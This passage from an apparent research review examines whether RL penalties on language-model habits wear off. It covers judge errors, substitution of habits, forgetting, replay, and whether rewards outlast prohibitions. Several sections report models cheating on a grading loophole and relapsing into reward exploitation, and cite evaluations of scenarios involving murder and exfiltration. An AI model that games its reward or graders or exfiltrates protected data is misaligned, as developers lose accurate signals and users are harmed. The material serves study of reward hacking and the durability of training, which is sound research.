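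Much of the benefit may have come from practice. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for their twins. Other copies that Schulz trained to imitate those answers without the rewards gained 3.35 points over the reference copies.

A second experiment therefore gave both copies in each pair the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards per update. One copy was rewarded only for "B, then A", and the other for randomly chosen answers. Both then learned a different game, with three turns and three options, from correct examples. The copies given consistent rewards gained 8.67 points more than the others over the first eight updates and were ahead in all 16 pairs.

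Schulz also tried to explain the advantage in the first experiment, using a simplified mathematical model of each copy. The model combined the copy's starting answers with its Jacobian, which describes how small changes to the weights would change those answers. Before the new training began, the model predicted the advantage well. When both twins had the same Jacobian and differed only in their starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished. So the copies with control learned faster because each update moved their answers further in the right direction, and a test of their answers alone would not have shown this.

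If the same happens in larger models, the late copy in a probe test could respond more strongly to a new penalty than the early one. This could hide habituation to the old penalty unless the experimenter compared responses to both penalties. But Schulz studied only two small models, trained only part of their weights, and rewarded a rule they had already learned in a very simple game. The 64 updates are also too few to show what thousands would do. It is unclear whether rewards have to depend on the model's answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. Schulz suggests testing this in a real training run by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of prompts. If the effect holds, later learning should be slower.

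## What happens to penalized behaviors in long training runs

Few published training runs apply one penalty long enough to show whether its effect wears off. Most last a few hundred steps, and many reports give only the behavior's rate at the end. The most detailed record is from the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the source of the "Okay" example, which covers 20 penalties of 0.5 each over 200 steps. The most common habits became much rarer but didn't quite disappear, while some rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

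### Twenty penalties in one run

Every five steps, the language model that wrote the penalties (the proposer) read 32 rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, and could add one penalty. If the judge model then found no case of a penalized habit in a whole step, the system could remove its penalty.

The filler penalty, which covered "Okay" openings, stayed in force until the end because the habit persisted at a low rate. The penalties for asking several questions at once and for crediting patients with an insight they had not yet expressed stayed for the same reason. Other habits vanished quickly, including five that the proposer found after step 150, such as overusing dashes and assuring patients that an exercise would not be a burden.

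At the end of training, the judge checked replies to 1,000 new conversations for all 20 habits. A model trained without penalties averaged more than four habits per reply, and the penalized model averaged fewer than two. The unpenalized model's average had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around 1.5. The penalties may therefore have prevented most of the growth without bringing the average much below its starting level. They also improved the counseling. On MindEval, which rates simulated sessions from 1 to 6, the penalized model scored 3.84 late in training and the other model 3.39. The gap was at least as large with two other grading models.

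The rare habits disappeared surprisingly fast. In the simple model of a single behavior, a penalty's expected effect shrinks as the behavior becomes rarer, so rare habits should take the longest to eliminate. The way the proposer found these habits may partly explain the result. A habit had to appear in at least two of the 16 groups, and therefore in at least 6% of the 32 rollouts. A habit with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about 4% of the time. Because there are many possible habits, some that rare would probably pass by chance, and the next batch would usually contain fewer cases of them whatever the penalty did. Earlier penalties on similar habits may also have helped.

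The rule for removing penalties roughly indicates how rare a habit had to become. If 1% of rollouts still showed the habit, about 0.6% of steps would contain no cases, compared with about 60% if 0.1% of rollouts did.

If a habit came back after the system removed its penalty, the proposer could add the penalty again. It never did so in the counseling run, although the habits found after step 150 had little time to return. In a second experiment, in which a model wrote short stories, the proposer brought back one of 15 penalties. This was a penalty for excessive length, first added at step 25 and reintroduced at step 45. The two versions were not identical, since the first described stories of well over 2,000 words and the second described stories of more than 2,500. Still, the reward model apparently kept favoring long stories, and the habit returned after the penalty was removed.

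### Why a habit might level off

Baldo and colleagues do not report any habit that became common again while it was still penalized. But a habit that levels off above zero could mean that the model has become less responsive to the penalty. It could also mean that the reward model still favors the habit, that the judge makes mistakes, or just that the decline is slow. These four explanations predict different curves.

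| Explanation | Rate under a constant penalty | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Falls, then rises if the reward model still favors the habit | The penalty works better after a period without it |
| Opposing reward | Falls to a steady level | A larger penalty lowers the level |
| False alarms by the judge | The measured rate levels off while the true rate keeps falling | People who read the flagged replies find few real cases |
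| Cases missed by the judge | Falls more slowly, or rises if missed cases earn enough | People find the habit in unflagged replies |
| Slow decline | Keeps falling, but ever more slowly | A longer run ends with a lower rate |

Comparing common and rare habits doesn't help much in distinguishing habituation from other explanations. The model was penalized most often for common habits, so habituation would be strongest for those. But those habits had probably become common because the reward model favored them, and their higher starting rates also left more room for decline.

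As calculated earlier, an opposing reward can hold a habit at a steady rate under a KL penalty. It can also do this without a KL penalty if the reward model's preference for the habit varies between conversations. Suppose an "Okay" opening adds 0.8 to the score in 3% of conversations and 0.2 in the rest. A penalty of 0.5 on the opening then pushes the habit toward 100% in those 3% of conversations and toward 0% in the others, so the overall rate settles near 3%. The average would stop falling even though the penalty had worked wherever it exceeded the reward. A larger penalty should reduce the remaining habit, because Baldo and colleagues do not divide advantages by the group's spread, so the limit on large penalties in the *TAP* experiments would not apply here.

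The judge's errors are easiest to see in a formula. If p is the true rate of a habit, s the share of real cases that the judge catches and f the share of clean replies that it flags by mistake, then

measured rate = sp + f(1 − p)

If the judge detects 90% of real cases (s) and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies (f), a habit that falls from 60% to zero would appear to fall from 55% to 2%. Baldo and colleagues do not give the judge's error rate. They averaged four passes of the judge for the replies to new conversations, which reduces random errors but not errors that the judge repeats. False alarms must have been rare for the penalties that the system removed, since a false alarm rate of even 1% would almost always have flagged at least one of the 512 rollouts. There is no such evidence for the habits that persisted. It is also harder to decide whether a reply credits a patient with an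 insight too early than whether it has too many dashes.

Missed cases can even make a behavior spread under a penalty that never changes. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the grading, so that the model could pass without solving the problem. A solution that passed earned 3.5 points, and one that failed earned 0.5. A detector cut the reward for cheating to 0.5, but in some runs the researchers made it wrong 10% of the time. On average, cheating then earned

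0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure. In one such run, cheating reached about 20% of rollouts by step 100, and the model ended up cheating often. From the curve alone, one might conclude that the model had become used to the penalty. But cheating paid better than failing from the beginning, and the model needed time to discover this. If each detected case had cost 4 points instead of 3, cheating would have earned −0.1 on average.

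### Penalizing or discarding

The loophole experiment also tested discarding flagged rollouts before each update. After 200 steps with no countermeasure, the model cheated on about 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, penalties kept the rate near 0%, while discarding let it rise slowly to 0.9%, even though the model never trained on a successful cheat.

The simple model of a single behavior helps explain the difference. A penalty makes cheating less likely. If the developer instead discards every rollout that cheats, the advantages of the remaining rollouts average to zero, so the update has no direct effect on how often the model cheats. Related behaviors can still spread and make cheating more likely. In these runs, the model kept trying to override the grading in solutions that were correct anyway, and these attempts became more common.

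Discarding was also riskier with imperfect detectors. Cheating rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. But discarding reduced programming ability by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did at the same detector accuracy. When a detector flags an honest solution by mistake, a penalty discourages the model from writing good code, while discarding only removes that solution from training.

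*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes setting the reward to zero, the same as for a failed attempt, when a grader confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked or outside answer. The system then recalculated the group's advantages. The logged share of such solutions stayed below 2% throughout the run. This suggests that the measure remained effective, but Xiaomi's engineers had also removed many opportunities to cheat beforehand. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, a share just under 2% would still mean hundreds of confirmed cases per step.

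### Penalties on words, length and repetition

Other developers have penalized simpler features that software can count. JetBrains trained two versions of a coding assistant, Mellum 2, one of which was supposed to answer without reasoning aloud. In an early run, this version began to fill its answers with words like "wait" and "hmm". For the production run, the developers reduced the reward for a correct answer in three tiers, depending on how many of these words it contained. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages for math answers near the end of each run.

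| | Early run, no penalty | Production run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection words per answer | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Reflection words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The words appeared about 12 times less often per answer. Judging from the averages, their density fell 3.6-fold and the answers were about 3.4 times shorter. Kojic and colleagues do not say what else changed between the two runs, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

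The few words that remained may have drawn little penalty. Wrong answers lost no reward for containing them, and if the lowest penalty tier began at two or more words, a single "wait" drew no penalty. A multi-turn version of the counseling experiment also left some repetition unpenalized. Each rollout contained up to four replies, but Baldo and colleagues penalized each habit only once per rollout, so opening all four replies with "Okay" drew the same penalty as opening one that way.

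*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares training runs with length penalties of different strengths. From the strongest penalty to the weakest, answers became smoothly longer, while accuracy first improved and then leveled off. This pattern would be expected from a balance between opposing rewards. However, each run used one strength from the start, so the results don't show whether a model still responds to a penalty it has received for a long time. Testing that would require changing the strength late in a run.

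A length penalty can keep working until the end of a run. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of training a model to reason about sound. With ordinary GRPO, answers shrank almost to nothing. With the paper's own method, answers grew explosively when there was no length penalty but stayed within a narrow range of lengths throughout training when there was one. The penalty therefore still had a large effect at the end of the run, even though answer length had almost stopped changing.

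Some length penalties become stricter as the model improves. One formula in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares each answer with the current correct answers to the same prompt:

penalty term = σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

If correct answers average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, an answer of 2,000 tokens has a penalty term of 0.12. If training reduces the average to 1,500 and the standard deviation to 500, the term for the same answer rises to 0.73. An answer of average length always gets 0.5, so the penalty continues to apply however short the answers become.

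A penalty can also change behavior more than the developer intended. *DLER* (2025) describes a run in which answers longer than 4,000 tokens received no reward, yet the average length leveled off at 2,000. On many hard prompts, all 16 answers scored zero and provided no training signal, so easy prompts, which short answers can solve, had too much influence. Filtering out prompts that were too hard or too easy let the model use more of the allowed length.

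How strong a penalty needs to be can depend on how well the model is doing. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that favored short answers among the correct ones but long answers among the wrong ones, so that the model would think longer about problems it could not yet solve. After enough training, the model instead lengthened its answers by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the repetition and improved results on other tests, especially when it applied only to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole answer.

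When most answers were wrong, the incentive to lengthen them was stronger, so the repetition penalty had to be stronger too. A constant penalty could therefore seem to wear off if the problems became harder during training, and to strengthen if the model got better at solving them. Yeo and colleagues suggest adjusting such penalties during training.

### When one habit replaces another

A penalty can eliminate the behavior it targets without improving the model, if a new bad habit replaces the old one. Baldo and colleagues saw this when they tried to correct the reward model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of counseling replies. The preferred reply in each pair had none of the 20 habits and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model, which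 predicted human preferences about as accurately as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%).

When the researchers trained a policy on the new reward model alone, its score again kept rising while the quality of its counseling first improved and then declined. When they added the proposer and the judge, they found 15 habits, most of them different from the original 20. Conversational filler was no longer on the list. New entries included calling a patient's own observation "really useful" and ending a conversation with a bare "Night." The last of these made replies too short, whereas many of the original habits had made them too long. A few of the original habits remained, such as asking several questions at once.

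Researchers need to measure a penalized habit separately from the overall quality of the replies to distinguish habituation, in which the old habit comes back, from substitution, in which another flaw replaces it. When a model replaces "Okay" openings with another flaw, researchers who track only overall quality might conclude that the correction has worn off, and those who track only the openings might conclude that it has solved the problem.

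A new habit is harder to identify when it resembles the old one. In the original counseling run, the proposer wrote five penalties for lecturing patients about how a technique works or why a symptom matters, at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. A further check rejected any candidate that an active penalty already covered, so each new penalty must have seemed different enough from the earlier ones, or the system had already removed them. The model may have shifted to kinds of lecturing that the existing penalties did not cover, or the proposer may have described much the same behavior five times. Measuring the overall rate of lecturing, alongside the rates for the five narrower habits, would help distinguish these explanations.

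Habits can also spread to unscored text. In the story-writing experiment without penalties, the reward model scored only the finished story, yet the share of the model's reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. A penalty on only the final answer could therefore miss part of a habit.

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's engineers had an agent look for ways to cheat in the training environments before training began. They fixed the weaknesses it found and had it search again. It kept finding new ones, so they repeated the process until it could find no more. They also kept checking for new shortcuts during training, since the changing policy might discover ones the agent had missed.

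### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the probe test on a language model or measured the effect of one constant penalty over thousands of updates, although an appendix somewhere could contain an example. One obstacle is the computing time required. The runs in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* lasted only 180 to 480 steps, yet the slowest run in each setting took at least 576 hours of GPU time.

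*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) comes closest to a probe test. The researchers applied the same length penalty to two copies of a model, saved after 5,000 and 50,000 steps of pretraining. The late copy became accurate and brief, but training failed for the early copy. They explain that the early copy had not yet learned from answers of medium length, so it still needed long ones. Neither copy had received the penalty before, so the result shows that starting behavior matters but cannot show whether models habituate.

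Hu, Liu and colleagues describe a much longer run with ProRL v2, an NVIDIA training recipe that lasts for more than 3,000 steps. NVIDIA says the length penalty switches on and off at regular intervals, for example 100 updates on and 500 off. Five such cycles would fit into 3,000 steps.

An experimenter could turn this schedule into a probe test by training a copy of the model without the length penalty in each cycle and comparing the two models' answer lengths after 100 updates. If the difference shrank from the first cycle to the fifth, even when the starting lengths were similar, the model would have become less responsive to the penalty. As in the original design, a longer pause and an unfamiliar penalty would then help to distinguish habituation from a general slowdown in learning.

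## What remains after the reward or penalty stops

A length penalty that switches off for 500 updates at a time can control length only if some of its effect lasts through each pause. If training stops too, the whole effect lasts because the model's weights no longer change.

Further training can undo the effect in two ways. Training on something unrelated can erode it, because every behavior shares weights with many others. A reward that favors the old behavior can also reverse it. That reward may be new, or it may have been present all along but outweighed by the penalty.

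### What forgetting leaves behind

When an animal stops responding because the rewards have stopped, rest alone often brings the response back, but rest does nothing to a stored model. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) looked for a similar recovery within a single prompt, using linear transformers, which keep a running memory of the text they have read. Some versions learned an association from the prompt and unlearned it when later examples contradicted it, but the association hardly came back afterward. In two-layer models, an apparent recovery of 8% shrank to 0.3% once the researchers added controls, although some other variants showed recoveries above 5%.

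In networks, as in animals, much of the original learning can survive. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then a second. Within 150 steps of starting the second, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data. Its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if the model had finished the second task before the retraining. The retraining did not cover that other half, so the model must have kept most of what it had learned about it.

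*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) mentions older experiments in which training small networks on some associations could restore unrelated ones they had forgotten. This resembles spontaneous recovery, though it takes further training rather than rest.

Similarly, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model whose safety training has weakened relearns it substantially faster than it first learned it. But relearning takes longer after more contrary training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that used only half the rules, and finally on the full grammar again. The longer the middle stage lasted, the more steps the network needed before it used the omitted rules again. For the lowest-level rules, it needed more steps than an untrained network did.

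Fast relearning makes it cheaper to restore a good habit. It probably also helps a penalized habit to return.

### Erosion by unrelated training

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four ways of training two small models to ignore such hints. One method used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instruction data.

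After the fine-tuning, all the models followed wrong hints more often. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with the reinforcement-learning method, the rate rose from 4% to 19% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Across both models, the four methods lost between 19% and 67% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also raised the rate in the original models, which had never learned to ignore hints. In the original Llama, it rose from 56% to 70%. Once the researchers subtracted this general increase, none of the methods showed a clear loss.

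The gap between the original Llama and the reinforcement-learning version stayed at about 51 percentage points but shrank by about a third in log-odds. Log-odds are a fairer measure when one of the rates is as low as 4%, so some of the effect probably eroded.

Erosion can go much further. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested two published versions of Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had trained both to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which should reduce self-interested misbehavior. One version learned this only from example answers. The other was first trained on synthetic documents, an additional stage called midtraining. In simulated scenarios that test for murder and exfiltration (secretly moving protected material out of a system), the original model misbehaved about 40% to 46% of the time, compared with 12%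 for the version without midtraining and 4% for the version with it.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on generic questions that the original model had answered. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Meanwhile, scores on difficult science questions rose, so a developer who tracked only ability would have thought the training was going well.

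Some of their other comparisons suggest that overwriting is part of the cause. The new behavior was stored in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Continuing to train that adapter eroded the behavior more than merging the adapter into the model and training a new one.

The order of training also made a large difference. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 generic examples into the 10,000 that taught the philosophy, the model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios. When a model learned the philosophy first and trained on generic examples afterward, the rate returned to 41%. The second figure comes from a separate run, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, generic training seems to weaken the desired behavior much less when examples of that behavior remain in the mix.

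Behavior acquired early may last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shaped a model's tendencies during pretraining and found that they persisted through later training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. This was a fairly mild test, because the multiple-choice questions had already appeared in an earlier stage of training.

### Reversal by an opposing reward

Suppose a penalty has reduced "Okay" openings to 1% of replies. The developer then removes the penalty, but the reward model still gives these openings higher scores. The formula derived earlier for a single behavior predicts that the habit will return slowly at first. If ηc is 0.1, where c is now the reward for the habit, the rate is only about 2% after 500 updates. It reaches 10% after about 950 updates and 50% after about 1,080. If the penalty had reduced the habit to 0.1%, it would take about 9,000 updates to get back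 to 1%.

This is the earlier decline in reverse, so it starts slowly. A developer who checked the model a few hundred updates after removing the penalty could easily conclude that the habit was permanently gone. In a real run, sampling noise would make the timing less regular. A KL penalty toward a reference model that often writes "Okay" would speed up the return.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that switched from exploiting a flaw in their reward to solving problems honestly, then went back to exploiting it. To find out why, the researchers limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit in stages from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter. On easier problems, one model never went back to cheating, while another, which solved fewer of them, still did. The researchers think cheating returns when honest solutions earn too little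 reward compared with cheating.

A harder test is to train a model against what it has learned. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They devoted 5% of a reinforcement-learning run to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a version from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

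| Evaluation | Version before reinforcement learning | Version trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training on beneficial traits protected the model much better against the side effects of fine-tuning on bad medical advice than against the direct effect on its medical advice. The average loss was about 70% smaller on the three broader evaluations, which measure the side effects, but only a fifth smaller on medical advice.

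It is unclear whether the beneficial traits were responsible. The comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well.

### How replay preserves a behavior

Developers can also keep some of the old experience in later training, which is called replay. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied how it affects a choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They began with an idealized learner that counts how often each choice has earned a reward. Suppose people have rewarded it for following the rule n times and never for breaking it. The learner then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. After m rewards there, it breaks the rule with probability

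(1 + m) / (2 + n + m)

A learner with n rewards for following the rule breaks it half the time once it has had an equal number of opposing rewards, m, so 1,000 rewards take 1,000 opposing ones to offset. But the first violation will more likely than not come much sooner, within 12 decisions when n is 100 and within 37 when n is 1,000.

Long earlier training does not protect a learner that forgets. If each new reward moves its probability of breaking the rule a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, at most seven rewards for the task will bring that probability to 50%.

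The researchers then trained small neural networks on 144 situations. In 60 of these, people never rewarded the task over the rule. The networks trained for 20,000 rounds with rewards from people, then for 3,000 rounds in which only the task earned a reward. Some networks predicted which choice would earn the reward, while others learned from their own rewards by reinforcement learning. Half of the networks in this comparison trained only on the newest observation, and the other half trained on random samples from their whole history. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule in those 60 situations after the last round.

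| How the network learned | No replay | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the rewarded choice | Over 99% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.01% or less |

The networks without replay reversed completely, and those that predicted rewards did so after three or four encounters with each situation. Full replay prevented this because the networks kept training on the old rewards. By the end, they had met each situation about 139 times under the old rewards and 21 times under the new ones, so about 87% of the replayed experience still favored the rule. The predicting network's 12% is close to the share of new experience, 13%. The reinforcement-learning network kept making the choice that had more often earned a reward. With many more rounds of task rewards, it would presumably have switched.

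Because replay keeps a reward partly in force, we can learn little from it about what remains after the reward ends. Limited replay preserved the effect of the old rewards much less well. When the predicting network replayed only its latest 2,000 observations, it adjusted to the new rewards about 19 times as fast as with full replay.

Replay can preserve bad behavior too. In a second experiment, the networks had 2,000 rounds of task rewards and then 20,000 rounds with rewards from people. The predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time at the end, while the version without replay fell below that rate within about 30 rounds. A developer should therefore choose which experience to replay rather than replay all of it. These networks are tiny, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed but not yet run the same experiment on a language model.

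### Do rewarded goals outlast prohibitions?

According to one argument from AI alignment research, rewarding something good should have a more lasting effect than penalizing something bad. For example, a programming agent rewarded for fixing bugs would learn to look for them, fix more of them and earn more rewards. The goal would lead the agent back to situations that strengthen the goal, and the goal would also become more sophisticated along the way.

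Suppose an agent is penalized for deleting a user's files. It learns not to delete them, and the penalties stop. Avoiding an expected penalty may strengthen the prohibition slightly, but obeying it does not lead the agent to new situations where it can practice it. The prohibition stays simple, and as the agent's other goals keep developing, it may find ways around the prohibition. On this view, developers should reward the agent for protecting files instead of penalizing it for deleting them.

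One objection is that only differences in reward matter. If every available action earns the same reward, positive or negative, there is nothing to reinforce. Further training then doesn't strengthen the habits of an agent that always fixes the bug, or of one that faces bugs it can never fix. But an agent can keep learning from a prohibition if it often faces a real choice between obeying and disobeying.

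A related objection is that the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, which is exactly true in GRPO. In the earlier group of 16 replies, rewarding the twelve without "Okay" by 0.5 would give the same advantages as penalizing the other four by 0.5, so the updates would be identical. Defenders of the argument reply that this equivalence holds for the best possible policy but not for a policy that is still learning, because rewards strengthen a routine and penalties weaken it. In GRPO, however, subtracting the group mean removes that difference at every step.

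The argument is stronger if it compares different behaviors instead of comparing rewards with penalties. Protecting files involves more than not deleting them, such as making backups and checking what depends on a file. But avoidance can also take skill if the agent has to plan ahead to prevent a likely disaster. A defender of the argument can answer that this agent gets practice because its surroundings are dangerous, whereas an agent with a positive goal seeks practice out.

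That difference can only matter if the agent influences which situations it meets. In ordinary language-model training, developers choose the prompts, so a preference for fixing bugs does not bring the model more bugs to fix. An agent that works through long tasks has more influence over what it meets. Brennan and colleagues drew situations at random, whatever the network did. In their counting model, reversing n earlier rewards takes about n opposing ones, in either direction. This result fits the objection but doesn't test the argument, because the learner could not affect which situations it met.

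The other experiments also don't settle whether the effects of rewards or penalties last longer. The beneficial traits in the OpenAI study lasted fairly well, but they included avoiding unnecessary risks, which resembles a prohibition, and the study had no comparison with penalties. Ignoring a misleading hint is also closer to a prohibition, and much of the effect of that training survived 125 steps of fine-tuning. The philosophy of impermanence is a positive outlook, yet one version lost 88% of its effect. The experiments differ too much in their models, methods and amounts of later training to rank rewards against penalties. A fair test would reward one copy of a model for protecting files and penalize another for deleting them until both copies deleted equally few files, then give both the same further training.

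Animals also provide a reason to doubt that prohibitions are fragile. The dogs that stopped eating after a shock never found out whether eating was safe again. An agent that never tries an act gets no new practice in avoiding it, but also gets no reward that could revive the act. For the same reason, the language model that never produced the movie quote did not start producing it, even though the quote would have earned a reward. A network's prohibition is less secure than the dogs' avoidance in one respect, because training on something else can shift the shared weights until the model tries the act again.

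### Making a trained behavior last

The simplest precaution is to leave the penalty in place during later training, on prompts that used to produce the habit. The penalty hardly affects the updates unless the habit starts to return. The main drawbacks are the judge's computing time and any false alarms. If the model learned the behavior from examples, the equivalent is to keep some of those examples in the new training data. They should probably be varied, because *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that safety training rebounds more strongly after fine-tuning on less diverse data.

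How much maintenance is enough depends on what it has to counteract. A modest share may be enough to counter erosion, although none of these experiments establishes a minimum. More is needed to counter an opposing reward. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 for "Okay" on every prompt, while the penalty applies to a random tenth of them. The penalty has to exceed 3 to outweigh the reward on average if the model cannot tell which prompts carry it. A model that can tell may learn to avoid "Okay" only on those prompts.

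To find out what would remain without the penalty, a developer can train a copy of the model further without it and measure the habit repeatedly. An untreated model should go through the same further training for comparison. Without that comparison, Gupta and colleagues would have mistaken a general increase in suggestibility for a relapse. When comparing several methods, it also helps to give each the same amount of training, as *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does, so that a method does not seem more durable merely because it trained for longer.

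The measurements should also cover unfamiliar contexts. Gupta and colleagues always placed the hint at the start of the prompt during training. Two of their methods removed over 90% of the harmful effect of hints at the start, but less than 10% of the effect of hints at the end. Testing only the familiar position would have made the training look far more reliable than it was.

A penalty may still be necessary after the penalized behavior stops, because the components that produce the behavior can remain intact. Gupta and colleagues identified a few components that carry a hint's influence to the answer in the original models. When they reset these components in the trained models to their values without a hint, 60% to 91% of the remaining errors disappeared. The training had evidently weakened the hint's influence but left the components that carry it in place.

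Waiting for a habit to return before correcting it can leave more of the habit in place. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studied models that learn to answer questions about videos without relying on what the videos show. The researchers applied the same penalty for the same number of steps to copies saved before and after this shortcut had become established. Their measure of the shortcut fell to 0.60 in the early copy but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the late one. The late copy still relied more on the shortcut at the end, but it was not necessarily less responsive to the penalty, because the two copies started at different levels.
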